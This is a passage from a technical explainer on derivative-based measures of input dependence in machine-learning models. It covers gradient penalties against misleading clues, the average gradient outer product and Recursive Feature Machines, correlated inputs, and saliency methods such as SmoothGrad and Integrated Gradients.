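Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square added in a random corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but 55% on the test images. When the penalty was applied to the square's pixels, test accuracy rose to 96%, matching the same kind of network on digits without squares.

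Another test used 30 measurements from breast cancer cases and added four irrelevant flower measurements to each case, matched so that the flower measurements also revealed the class. Removing the flower measurements at test time lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81% but made almost no difference to a network trained with the penalty.

λ is usually chosen by accuracy on held-out data, but this can fail because held-out data often contain the same misleading clue. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ until the penalty and the ordinary loss are about equal in size. When λ is far too large, the network does no better than guessing.

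The penalty can also help when nobody knows which input is misleading. Ross and colleagues trained a network, found the inputs with the largest slopes, and trained a second network with a penalty on the slopes for those inputs. On the digits, the second network already matched the accuracy of a network trained without the squares. An expert still has to decide which of the resulting models relies on sensible inputs, because the procedure penalises useful inputs as readily as misleading ones.

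### Setting first-layer weights to zero

Setting weights to zero gives a stronger guarantee. In the one-hidden-layer network, x_j enters only through z_k = c_k + Σ_j a_kj x_j, so if a_kj is zero for every hidden unit k, the output cannot depend on x_j. In the network that Horel and Giesecke trained on the eight-variable function, setting the 25 weights on x_8 to zero would reduce D_8 from 0.0000042 to exactly 0 for any distribution of inputs.

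A grouped penalty on the weights, Σ_j √(Σ_k a_kj²), lets training set all of an input's weights to zero. After each gradient step, the software reduces the norm of each input's weight vector by a fixed amount, or sets the vector to zero if its norm is smaller than that amount. This simple formula, which the kernel method lacks, works because each weight belongs to only one input.

Weights are a less direct measure of dependence than slopes, though. In a network with max(0, z) units, dividing all the first-layer weights and the constants c_k by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged but makes this penalty ten times smaller. The later layers therefore need a penalty too, or training can shrink this one without dropping any input. An input can also have nonzero weights without affecting the output, because the effects of two hidden units can cancel.

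The approach also requires each input to have its own weights. A convolutional network applies the same weights across the whole image, so no pixel has its own. For an input to be dropped, any connection that carries it past the first layer must be zero too.

When a rule bans one particular input, the simplest solution is to remove that input and retrain. This was impossible with the grey squares, because they appeared in different corners and covered pixels that were useful in other images. Ross and colleagues also prefer a penalty when people's labels of which inputs are irrelevant may be wrong.

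### Why zero slopes at the training points are not enough

A derivative penalty cannot guarantee that the function ignores an input, as zero weights can. A squared penalty leaves a useful input with some slope at any finite strength. In the linear example, a penalty strength of 1,000 still leaves a weight of a/1,001.

Even a penalty of exactly zero does not prove independence, as the earlier examples with gaps and discrete inputs showed. Suppose a dataset records age in whole years, and the model contains the term

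f(x) = x − sin(2πx)/(2π),

where x is age. The slope is 1 − cos(2πx), which is zero at every whole number, so the penalty on age is zero. Yet f(40) = 40 and f(41) = 41, so the model makes full use of age. Strengthening the penalty makes such a solution more attractive in training, because it keeps all the predictive value of age and adds nothing to the penalty.

Checking the slopes at ages such as 40.5 would reveal the problem, as would redrawing each applicant's age and comparing the outputs. Checking the slopes on new applicants would not, since their ages are whole numbers too. The random shades in the digit experiment were a similar check. The penalised network passed, which is better evidence that it had stopped relying on the squares than a low penalty would have been.

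## What if the function depends on combinations of inputs?

Some functions use every input and are still simple. The function sin(x_1 + x_2) depends on both inputs, so no correct method can drop either one. But it depends only on their sum, so raising x_1 by 0.3 and lowering x_2 by 0.3 never changes the output. You can't tell this from D_1 and D_2, because they are equal and positive both for this function and for sin(x_1) + sin(x_2), which doesn't depend only on the sum.

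Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, give three equivalent descriptions of a smooth function that varies along only r directions. The function depends on the inputs only through r weighted sums of them. Its output doesn't change when the input moves at right angles to a certain r-dimensional subspace. Its gradient lies in that subspace at every input, which is why we can use derivatives to find the directions.

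### The average gradient outer product

The average gradient outer product of f is the d × d matrix

M = E[∇f(X) ∇f(X)ᵀ], with entries M_jk = E[∂f/∂x_j (X) · ∂f/∂x_k (X)].

The diagonal entries M_jj are the D_j from the earlier sections, and the off-diagonal entries come from products of different slopes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, M_jk² is at most D_j · D_k, so if D_j is zero, every entry in row j and column j is zero too.

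Let v be a unit vector. The slope of f along v is ∇f · v, and its average square is vᵀMv. D_j is the special case in which v points along the x_j axis. The average squared slope is largest along the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue, and it equals that eigenvalue.

The rank of M is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. If f varies along only r directions, all its gradients lie in an r-dimensional subspace, so the rank is at most r. A rank of 3 therefore proves that f uses at least three directions, and exactly three if the average covers a whole box and the gradient is continuous. A gap in the data can hide a direction, as it can hide a variable. An estimate from n points also has rank at most n.

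For f = x_1 + x_2, the gradient is (1, 1) everywhere, so all four entries of M are 1. For f = x_1x_2, the gradient is (x_2, x_1), so the diagonal entries are the averages of x_2² and x_1², and both off-diagonal entries are the average of x_1x_2. The table gives the results for independent, uniform inputs.

| Function | Range of inputs | D_1 and D_2 | M_12 | Eigenvalue for (1, 1) | Eigenvalue for (1, −1) |
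|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 + x_2 | any | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x_1x_2 | −1 to 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| x_1x_2 | 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 7/12 | 1/12 |

The sum x_1 + x_2 depends on only one direction in input space, while the product x_1x_2 depends on two, because it equals ¼(x_1 + x_2)² − ¼(x_1 − x_2)². When both inputs are positive, the product's slopes in x_1 and x_2 are also positive, so it is steeper along the sum direction than along the difference direction.

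M_12 measures whether the two slopes tend to have the same sign, not whether the inputs interact. In the table, it is 1 for a sum, which has no interaction, and can be 0 for a product, which is purely an interaction.

For the eight-variable function, the matrix's only nonzero off-diagonal entry is about 0.281, for x_5 and x_6. The function is steeper along x_5 + x_6 (eigenvalue 0.768) than along x_5 − x_6 (0.206). The matrix has rank 7, so the seven relevant variables can't be replaced by fewer weighted sums.

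M, like D_j, is sensitive to the units of the inputs and to ripples in the function. If x_2 is measured in units ten times smaller, x_1 + x_2 becomes x_1 + 0.1x_2, and the top eigenvector turns from (1, 1) towards the x_1 axis, although the rank stays at 1. In an example from Tansley and colleagues, adding the ripple 0.1 cos(100x_1) to the function x_2 barely changes the output but turns the top eigenvector from the x_2 axis to the x_1 axis.

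### Recursive Feature Machines

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, use the matrix to improve the predictor itself. A kernel predictor usually treats two inputs as more similar the closer they are. Ordinary distance counts every direction equally, including directions that have nothing to do with the outcome. A Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) learns a better distance:

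1. Set M to the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance.
2. Fit a kernel predictor with the similarity exp(−γ|x − z|_M), where |x − z|_M² = (x − z)ᵀM(x − z) and γ is a chosen constant.
3. Compute the average gradient outer product of the fitted predictor at the training inputs.
4. Replace M with this matrix, or with a power of it such as the square root, and return to step 2.

People usually run at most ten rounds and keep the one that predicts best on validation data.

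Using M in the distance is equivalent to multiplying every input by M^(1/2). This stretches the directions in which the predictor is steep and shrinks the others. Suppose the outcome is x_1 + x_2 and the first fit gets the slopes right. The new distance between two inputs is then the difference between their sums. The points (0, 0) and (1, −1) are at distance zero, so an example at one is as informative as an example at the other. RegFeaL also alternates between fitting and reweighting, but it reweights single variables.

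The method amplifies misleading directions as readily as useful ones. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained an RFM on 553 photographs of aeroplanes and trucks. Each training and test image had a small star in the corner, and the star's colour indicated the class. Training accuracy was 100% in every round, while test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100% as the matrix concentrated on the star.

The diagonal can help someone notice such a clue. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a neural network to detect lipstick in photographs of faces, the largest diagonal entries belonged to pixels around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with one person's lowered the network's 91% test accuracy by only about 4 points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.

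### xRFM and tables of data

Kernel methods compare every pair of training examples, which becomes too slow for large datasets. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by splitting the data first. It fits a kernel predictor to a sample, takes the top eigenvector v of the predictor's matrix, and divides the examples at the median value of v · x. It repeats this until no group has more than 60,000 examples, then trains a separate RFM on each group. It uses validation data to choose between the whole matrix and only its diagonal. If it uses only the diagonal, it stretches each variable in proportion to √D̂_j.

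Beaglehole and colleagues compared xRFM with 31 other methods on the TALENT benchmark. The table shows some results for its 100 regression datasets, with error given relative to the spread of the outcomes.

| Method | Average rank | Typical error | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|
| xRFM | 4.7 | 0.311 | 20% of datasets |
| TabPFN-v2 (pretrained transformer) | 6.6 | 0.323 | 20% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 7.8 | 0.336 | 7% |
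| Kernel regression with ordinary distance | 12.3 | 0.373 | 3% |

The last row suggests that learning the distance matters a great deal, although xRFM also uses a wider choice of kernels. The comparison with TabPFN-v2 is harder to interpret because memory limits restricted TabPFN-v2 to 10,000 examples per dataset. xRFM came third on the 200 classification datasets. On 17 larger datasets from another benchmark, it was best at regression and second at classification.

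Beaglehole and colleagues look at the largest diagonal entries of M and its top eigenvector to see which variables a model relies on. For house prices in California, the largest entry was longitude, which fits with higher prices near the coast. In a breast cancer model, the top eigenvector had opposite signs for the concavity of cell nuclei and the variability of their compactness, so the two push the prediction in opposite directions. But M is the same for f and −f, so we cannot tell from it which one raises the predicted risk. These readings are plausible, but nobody knows the right answer for these datasets, and Beaglehole and colleagues leave the comparison with other importance measures to future work.

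Splitting also shows where a variable matters. In a synthetic example, the outcome depended on x_1, x_3 and x_5 when x_0 was positive, and on x_9, x_11 and x_13 otherwise. A single matrix would list all seven variables, while xRFM split on x_0 and found the right three in each group. Because x_0 no longer affects the true outcome within a group, an auditor who read only the groups' matrices could miss it, so the split directions need checking too.

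### When the matrix finds the right directions

An RFM can improve only if its early, inaccurate predictors already slope in the right directions. In May 2026, Zhu, Davis and colleagues proved in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* that this can happen. They assumed that the outcome is a polynomial in r weighted sums of d inputs, plus noise, and that each input is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability.

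With d^(p+δ) examples, where δ is between 0 and 1, kernel regression learns only the part of the polynomial with degree up to p. If that part varies along all r relevant directions, the top r eigenvectors of the fitted predictor's matrix converge to the relevant subspace as d grows. One test function is z + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24, where z is a weighted sum of 100 inputs. Predicting it accurately takes on the order of 100⁴, or 100 million, examples. The linear term is enough to identify the direction, so finding the direction takes on the order of 100^(1+δ) examples, or 1,000 for δ = ½. These are growth rates, not exact counts, and the error in the matrix shrinks slowly, at best roughly as d^(−1/4). In the simulations, though, the estimated direction was close to the true one while the prediction error was still large.

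Slopes work here, although earlier examples showed that they are risky for inputs with only two values. Since x_j² is always 1, we can rewrite any polynomial so that no variable has a power above 1. The rewritten polynomial's slope in x_j is exactly half the change in its output when x_j switches from −1 to 1. The fitted predictor's matrix approaches the matrix of this rewritten polynomial.

A more serious restriction is that each relevant direction must be spread over many inputs. Let U be the r × d matrix of weights, whose rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The theorem requires d/r times the largest squared length of any column of U, a measure of concentration, to grow more slowly than d^(1/2+δ/4). For a function of a single variable this number equals d, which is too large, so the theorem excludes the simplest case of variable selection. The simulations, some of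 which used directions made of about four inputs out of 100, suggest that recovery works more widely.

The theorem covers the first fit and the first change of distance, but the benefit for the second fit is still a conjecture. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) proves what happens in every round for linear predictors. It assumes that several outcomes depend linearly on a few directions, and that the inputs are uncorrelated, with equal variances and no heavy tails.

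If F is the matrix of fitted coefficients, the average gradient outer product, summed over outcomes, is FᵀF. Each round multiplies the inputs by B = (FᵀF + εI)^(1/4), where ε is a small constant that keeps every direction's weight above zero, and then refits F with a squared penalty of strength λ. With unlimited data, the first round finds the relevant directions exactly, and later rounds change only their weights. For λ = 0.3 and ε = 0.04, a direction with a true slope of 1 settles at a weight of 0.86, and an irrelevant one at 0.45.

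With n examples, B and F stay within a constant times √(d/n) of these ideal values, with high probability and in all rounds at once. The errors do not build up, even though every round reuses the same data. The guarantee does not cover nonlinear predictors or correlated inputs, whose directions may rotate from round to round.

According to Cheng and colleagues, the process also ends at an F that minimises the squared error plus a penalty. For very small ε, this penalty is proportional to the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues of FᵀF, which favours functions that depend on few directions. The penalty of Rosasco and colleagues instead sums the square roots of the diagonal entries, which favours functions that depend on few variables.

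Nonlinear RFMs can fail even with nearly all the data. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) trained RFMs to add two numbers a and b modulo 61. An RFM with a Gaussian kernel, trained on all the pairs with a ≠ b, got 0% of the 61 remaining pairs right. Moving one random pair from the training set to the test set raised accuracy to 98%. The original training set stays the same when a and b are swapped, and removing one pair breaks this symmetry. Removing both (a, b) and (b, a) each time did not help. These results are experimental and have not been proved.

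### Do the network's weights mirror the matrix?

Radhakrishnan and colleagues arrived at RFMs through the neural feature ansatz, a conjecture that training a neural network makes WᵀW proportional to M, or in later versions to a power of M. Here W is the first-layer weight matrix, with entries a_kj, so the jth diagonal entry of WᵀW is Σ_k a_kj², the total squared weight on x_j. If the conjecture is true, we could tell from the weights alone which variables and directions the network uses.

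For a network with one hidden layer, the gradient is Wᵀs(x), where s_k(x) = b_kψ′(z_k). So M = WᵀCW, where C is the average of s(x)s(x)ᵀ. M is proportional to WᵀW if the entries of s(x) are equally large on average and uncorrelated, but neither condition has to hold.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the conjecture on 121 tabular datasets, using networks with five hidden layers. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. They increased the correlation by starting the first-layer weights near zero and subtracting the initial weights before the comparison. Their proofs cover special cases, such as training on a single example with first-layer weights that start at zero.

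Tansley and colleagues proved a version for networks with L layers and no nonlinearity, in which WᵀW equals M^(1/L). The equality holds throughout training if adjacent layers start out suitably balanced. Otherwise, WᵀW and M^(1/L) approach each other when training includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. They also give a nonlinear counterexample, max(0, x_1) + max(0, x_2). A network with two hidden units can represent this function with W equal to the identity, so WᵀW is the identity too. If the four combinations of signs are equally likely, M has ½ on the diagonal and ¼ off it, and no power of M is proportional to the identity. Adding a third hidden unit with weights (1, 1) and an output weight of zero makes WᵀW exactly proportional to M without changing the function. This is possible because WᵀW depends on how the network represents the function, whereas M depends only on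 the function and the data.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the conjecture with an equation that must hold when training with weight decay has converged. At that point the derivative of the full training loss with respect to W is zero:

λW + (1/n) Σ_i u_i x^(i)ᵀ = 0,

where λ is now the strength of the weight decay and u_i is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to Wx^(i). Multiplying by Wᵀ turns u_i into the derivative with respect to the input, by the chain rule, and gives

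WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σ_i (∂ℓ_i/∂x) x^(i)ᵀ.

The right-hand side uses derivatives of the loss ℓ_i, not squared derivatives of the output. It also describes only the end of training. In experiments on images, its correlation with WᵀW was low for most of training and rose sharply near the end.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a case where the two accounts give different results. The outcome is 0.02x_1x_2 + x_3x_4, and all but one in 100,000 inputs are at (1, 1, 0, 0), where the slopes in x_3 and x_4 are zero. D_1 is about 0.0004 and D_3 about 0.000017. Because M is an average over the data, the rare inputs barely affect it, and it consists almost entirely of entries for x_1 and x_2. But fitting x_3x_4 takes much larger weights, since its coefficient is 50 times as large, so the weights do reflect the dependence on those rare inputs. After training, the cosine similarity with WᵀW, which is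 1 for proportional matrices, was 0.994 for the new formula and below 0.068 for M.

Such cases seem to matter little for prediction on ordinary data. Boix-Adsera and colleagues ran RFMs on 120 tabular datasets, updating the distance with either matrix. Average accuracy was 85.10% with the average gradient outer product, 85.22% and 84.99% with two versions of the new formula, and 83.71% without a learned distance. The gain from learning a distance is more than ten times the difference between the average gradient outer product and either version of the new formula, so these accuracies give no reason to prefer one matrix over the other.

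## What do derivatives show when inputs move together?

Suppose that x_1 and x_2 are equal at every data point, like the readings of two thermometers that always agree. For any number w, the function

f_w(x) = w x_1 + (1 − w) x_2

equals x_1 on all the data, so every choice of w gives the same predictions and the same error. But the slopes are w and 1 − w, so D_1 = w² and D_2 = (1 − w)².

| w | Function | D_1 | D_2 | √D_1 + √D_2 | D_1 + D_2 |
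|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x_1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ | ½x_1 + ½x_2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | x_2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10x_1 − 9x_2 | 100 | 81 | 19 | 181 |

Each pair of D values correctly describes its own function. With w = 1 the function does not depend on x_2, so D_2 is zero. With w = 10 it depends strongly on both inputs. If the first thermometer starts to read half a degree too high, the output rises by 5 when w = 10 and by 0.25 when w = ½.

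We cannot determine from the D values which input the true relation depends on, because every w fits the data equally well. If x_1 and x_2 are the activity of two genes that always switch on together, D_2 = 0 means that this model's output does not depend on the second gene, but that gene may still be the one that drives the response.

The value of w that training produces can be an accident of initialization. Because the two inputs are always equal, each step of gradient descent on a linear model changes both weights by the same amount and leaves their difference unchanged. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3, which gives D_1 = 0.49 and D_2 = 0.09. Swapping the starting values reverses the ranking of the two inputs.

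### What the penalties choose

The grouped penalty, Σ √D_j, equals |w| + |1 − w|. This is 1 for every w between 0 and 1 and larger outside that range, so minimizing it rules out 10x_1 − 9x_2 but does not distinguish between using one input and using both. A sum of squares, w² + (1 − w)², is smallest at w = ½, so minimizing it spreads the slope evenly. With ten copies of an input, each copy then gets a slope of 0.1 and a D_j of only 0.01, however important the quantity they record.

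Different units can break the tie. Suppose x_1 is a length in centimetres and x_2 is the same length in millimetres. A function that rises by 1 per centimetre has slope 1 if it uses x_1, but only 0.1 if it uses x_2. The grouped penalty then selects x_2 only because of its units. Standardising the inputs restores the tie.

The full objective of Rosasco and colleagues also penalises the norm of the function, which guarantees a single best solution. With a Gaussian kernel, swapping two identical inputs does not change the objective, so this solution must treat them alike. Therefore D̂_1 = D̂_2, and the method keeps both inputs or drops both.

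### Slopes along and across the data

When a function's two inputs are always equal, all the data lie on a line. More generally, data may lie on or near a surface with fewer dimensions than the input space. At each point on the surface, we can split the gradient into two parts. One part points along the surface, where an input can move slightly and stay realistic. The other is perpendicular to the surface.

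The gradient of f_w is (w, 1 − w). Its part along the line is (½, ½) for every w, and its part across the line is (w − ½, ½ − w). The data determine the part along the line but not the part across it, since functions that agree everywhere on a smooth surface are guaranteed to have the same slopes only along it.

The norm in the kernel method determines the second part, because it favours functions with no slope perpendicular to the data. In the earlier experiment with x_2 close to 0, that direction was the x_2 axis, so such a function did not depend on x_2. When two inputs are equal, the data lie on a line, and a function with no slope perpendicular to that line has equal slopes in both inputs and so depends on both. The kernel method therefore drops an input that hardly varies but keeps a redundant copy.

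In neural networks, much of the slope perpendicular to the data may be left over from the random starting weights. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) points out that gradient descent changes a layer's weights only by multiples of that layer's inputs. If the data lie on a flat surface through the origin, training without weight decay never changes the first-layer weights in directions perpendicular to that surface. A curved surface can span the whole input space, so this argument does not apply to it directly.

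Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of an image classifier's gradient lies along the surface containing the images. They trained a generative model on handwritten digits and used it to produce new images, so that they would know this surface exactly. It had 10 dimensions, in a space of 1,024 pixels. A classifier of these images was more than 99% accurate, but the part of its gradient along the surface averaged only 0.31 times the length of the whole gradient. For a random direction, the figure would be about 0.1.

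Σ D_j is the average squared length of the gradient. If every gradient had the average share of its length along the surface, 0.31, then only 0.31², or about 10%, of Σ D_j would come from slopes along the surface. The rest would describe how the classifier responds to changes that never occur in the data.

The share rose quickly early in training, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to make the classifier fail, raised the share to 0.68. Accuracy alone does not ensure a high share. Bordt and colleagues construct a problem in which a classifier makes no errors, yet its gradient is perpendicular to the surface for nearly half the data. They also note earlier evidence that one can alter a model's gradients without changing its predictions on the data.

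### Are slopes across the data a mistake?

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) requires models that agree on the support of the data to receive the same scores. In its example, x_2 = δx_1, and the two models are βx_2 and βx_2 + γ(x_2 − δx_1). They agree on all the data, but the slope in x_1 is 0 for the first and −γδ for the second. The plain gradient and three methods based on it gave x_1 a score of 0 in the first model and between 0.20 and 0.25 in the second, which the paper counts as a failure.

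That requirement suits an auditor who cares only about realistic inputs, but not one who bans any use of x_1, because the second model does depend on x_1. Slopes across the data can also do harm if the deployed model may receive unusual inputs, as when one thermometer drifts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a model's behaviour away from the data as extrapolation, which is a reason to distrust its predictions there, but the second model still depends on x_1.

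The time-series paper also requires a score of zero for any input that is independent of the output once the other inputs are known. If x_1 and x_2 are exact copies, each meets this condition once the other is known, so both would score zero even though they are the model's only inputs.

### Projecting the gradient onto the surface

One response is to keep only the part of the gradient along the surface. Aswani, Bickel and Tomlin (2011), in *Regression on Manifolds*, estimate this part from data, in three steps:

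1. Choose a point and give more weight to the examples near it.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of the nearby inputs. Its d leading eigenvectors, where d is the dimension of the surface, estimate the directions along the surface.
3. Fit a linear function to the nearby outcomes, with a penalty on the squared length of the part of its slope vector that points in the remaining directions.

Step 3 discourages slopes across the surface without forbidding them, so small errors in the estimated directions do less harm. As the number of examples n grows, the estimates converge to the true slopes along the surface. The error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(d+4)), where d is the dimension of the surface, so the rate does not depend on the number of inputs. On a one-dimensional surface, halving the error takes about 32 times as many examples.

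For a trained network, the gradient is already available, so only the directions along the surface need estimating. Projecting the gradient onto them is then simple, but the resulting entries can no longer be read as partial derivatives. Aswani and colleagues interpret a projected slope as the effect of changing a variable together with the variables tied to it, instead of changing it alone.

A projected slope therefore cannot serve as a test of dependence. When the two inputs are equal, the function x_1 has projected gradient (½, ½), so x_2 gets a nonzero slope even though the function does not depend on it. The function x_1 − x_2 depends on both inputs, but its projected gradient is then (0, 0). A version of the method with a lasso penalty is guaranteed to eventually find the right sign for every projected slope, including the zeros. With two equal inputs, it would therefore select both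 even if the true relation used only one.

Projection also depends on units, because changing the units changes which directions are perpendicular. If x_1 is a length in centimetres and x_2 is the same length in millimetres, the projected gradient of the function x_1 is about (0.01, 0.10). The larger entry belongs to x_2, which the function doesn't use.

### Correlated inputs that are not copies

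Horel and Giesecke ran a simulation with milder correlations, using three correlated pairs of inputs. They drew normal variables with correlations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, then converted each to a uniform variable. Their significance test still found all seven relevant variables every time.

Near-duplicate inputs are a much harder case. At a correlation of 0.5, about 75% of each input's variance is independent of the other, so the data contain many examples in which one input is high and the other is not. At a correlation of 0.99, only 2% is independent.

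Linear regression shows the consequences. Suppose the outcome is x_1 plus noise, so the true D_2 is zero. Both inputs and the noise have standard deviation 1, and there are 1,000 examples. The table gives the standard errors of the fitted slopes and the fitted function's average D_2 over repeated datasets.

| Correlation | Independent share of variance | Standard error of each slope | Standard error of the two slopes' sum | Average fitted D_2 |
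|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 0.2% | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

The sum of the slopes is the effect of raising both inputs by 1. Its error stays small because the inputs tend to rise together in the data, but how much of the effect belongs to each input becomes uncertain. Estimating each slope as precisely at a correlation of 0.99 as at 0.5 would take about 38 times as many examples.

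The theory behind the test does not cover exact copies, because it assumes that the inputs have positive density throughout a box. Near-copies can satisfy this assumption, but the theorem covers only the limit of infinite data, so it does not give the number of examples needed at a particular correlation.

### Treating correlated inputs as a group

If the data determine only the joint effect of several inputs, it makes sense to measure that effect, for example by redrawing the whole group at once from a single realistic example so that the new values stay consistent with one another. This estimates the group's total effect, provided the group is independent of the other inputs. For the two thermometers, the result equals the whole variance of the output for any value of w.

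The total effect of a single input can be misleading when inputs are correlated. *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty* (2025) notes that correlations typically make total effects smaller, because the other inputs carry some of the same information. For example, if f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 and the inputs are normal with variance 1 and correlation 0.99, the total effect of x_1 is only 0.02, even though D_1 is 1 and the function depends only on x_1. Together, the two inputs have a total effect of 1.

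Derivatives can bound a group's total effect, as described earlier for the flood model. The weighted bounds of Heredia are particularly useful for near-duplicates because they take account of the directions in which the data vary. For a group of normal inputs with covariance matrix Σ, the bound is

T_group ≤ E[∇fᵀ Σ ∇f],

where ∇f contains only the slopes for inputs in the group. With two inputs of variance 1 and correlation ρ, the right-hand side is D_1 + D_2 + 2ρM_12, where M_12 is the off-diagonal entry of the average gradient outer product. For 10x_1 − 9x_2 at ρ = 0.99, it is 100 + 81 − 178.2 = 2.8, which is exactly the function's variance. The unweighted bound multiplies D_1 + D_2 by the largest eigenvalue of Σ, here 1.99, and gives 360. It treats slopes across the line as if the data varied just as much in that direction.

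In the flood model with normal-type dependence, the correlations were only 0.3 and 0.5, so the weighted bounds could help less than they do with near-duplicate inputs.

*Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) points out that grouping inputs does not give the individual contribution of each one. The groups must also be independent of one another, so if every input is correlated with several others, the only valid group may contain them all.

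Some methods score inputs one at a time without assuming independence. For example, *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models* (2026) replaces variances with a general measure of statistical dependence. But if two inputs are exact copies, any score based only on the joint distribution of one input and the output must be the same for both, even if the function uses only one of them.

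Whether the loss of detail matters depends on the question. If a protected attribute and a close proxy are in the same group, an auditor cannot tell from the group's score which one a model uses. Because the auditor's question is about the function itself, they can still compute D_j for each input, or change the attribute alone and compare the outputs. A biologist cannot use these checks to find out which of two genes drives a response, and needs new data from cells in which only one of them is active.

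## How are saliency maps and attribution scores related to the average squared derivative?

D_j averages over many inputs, so it doesn't show which variables mattered in a single decision, such as the refusal of the loan applicant. Saliency maps and attribution scores are used to explain a single output. Most use the same partial derivatives as D_j, but they differ in where they evaluate the derivatives, whether they square them before averaging, and what they multiply them by.

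### Slopes at one input

A saliency map shows the size of each partial derivative at a single input x:

|∂f/∂x_j (x)|.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed such maps for an image classifier, with f as the score for one class. A colour pixel has three input values, and the map shows the largest of their three slopes. Simonyan and colleagues reasoned from linear models, in which the size of a weight shows how much a pixel matters. Near a given image, a network is roughly linear, and its slopes act as the weights.

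If we square the saliency values for x_j and average them over a sample of inputs, we get the data-point estimate D̂_j. Each saliency map therefore contributes one term to the average for each variable.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the variable's value:

x_j · ∂f/∂x_j (x).

For a linear function without a constant term, the products of each input and its derivative add up to the output. Suppose a loan score falls by 0.2 for each missed payment. The slope is −0.2 for everyone, but the product is −1 for an applicant with five missed payments and 0 for an applicant with none, which is closer to what the applicant wants to know. The disadvantage is that an input of 0 always gets an attribution score of 0. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a black ball on a white background. If black is coded as 0, the ball never appears on the map.

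### Averages over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues introduced, adds random normal noise to the whole input, computes the gradient at each of n noisy copies, and averages:

SmoothGrad_j = (1/n) Σ_i ∂f/∂x_j (x + ε^(i)).

Noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and the maps changed little beyond 50 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses similar settings.

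Positive and negative slopes can cancel in SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad-Squared avoids this by squaring each slope first:

(1/n) Σ_i (∂f/∂x_j (x + ε^(i)))².

This is the data-point estimate of D_j for a small cloud of inputs around x. Averaging it over a dataset estimates D_j for the data with noise added. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) found the method far more accurate than SmoothGrad in their tests. They describe it as an unpublished variant, although it was the default in SmoothGrad's public code.

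*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) uses "SmoothGrad Squared" to mean something different, the square of the SmoothGrad average, in which positive and negative slopes can still cancel. For f(x) = x² at x = 0, with noise of standard deviation σ, averaging the squared slopes gives 4σ² in expectation, while squaring the average slope gives a value that approaches 0 as the number of noise samples, n, grows.

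VarGrad, which *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) defines, is the variance of the slopes over the noisy copies. It follows that

SmoothGrad-Squared = SmoothGrad² + VarGrad,

just as D_j is the squared signed mean plus the variance of the slope. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, show that VarGrad depends only on higher derivatives, not on the gradient at x. For example, adding 100x_j to f raises every slope in x_j by 100 but leaves VarGrad unchanged. For a linear function VarGrad is zero for every variable, however large the weights, so it measures how much the slope varies and not whether f depends on x_j.

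### Averages along a path

Integrated Gradients compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of x_j as

IG_j = (x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

In practice, one approximates the integral with a sum:

1. Choose a baseline x′.
2. Place m evenly spaced points on the straight line from x′ to x.
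3. Compute the gradient at each point and average the results, keeping the signs.
4. Multiply the average slope in x_j by the change in x_j.

With a zero baseline and a single point placed at x, this reduces to gradient times input.

The mean squared slope along the path sets a limit on the score. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|IG_j| ≤ |x_j − x′_j| · √(mean squared slope in x_j along the path).

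If the mean squared slope between the baseline and the input is zero, the attribution score is zero too. But the score can also be zero when the mean squared slope is not, because positive and negative slopes can cancel. For example, for x² with a baseline of −1 and an input of 1, the mean squared slope is 4/3 but the score is 0.

### Saturation

The function f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) rises steeply from 0 and then levels off. Its slope is 5 exp(−5x). The table compares the methods for this function at x = 1, with a baseline of 0 and noise of standard deviation 0.15. D is for inputs distributed uniformly between 0 and 1.

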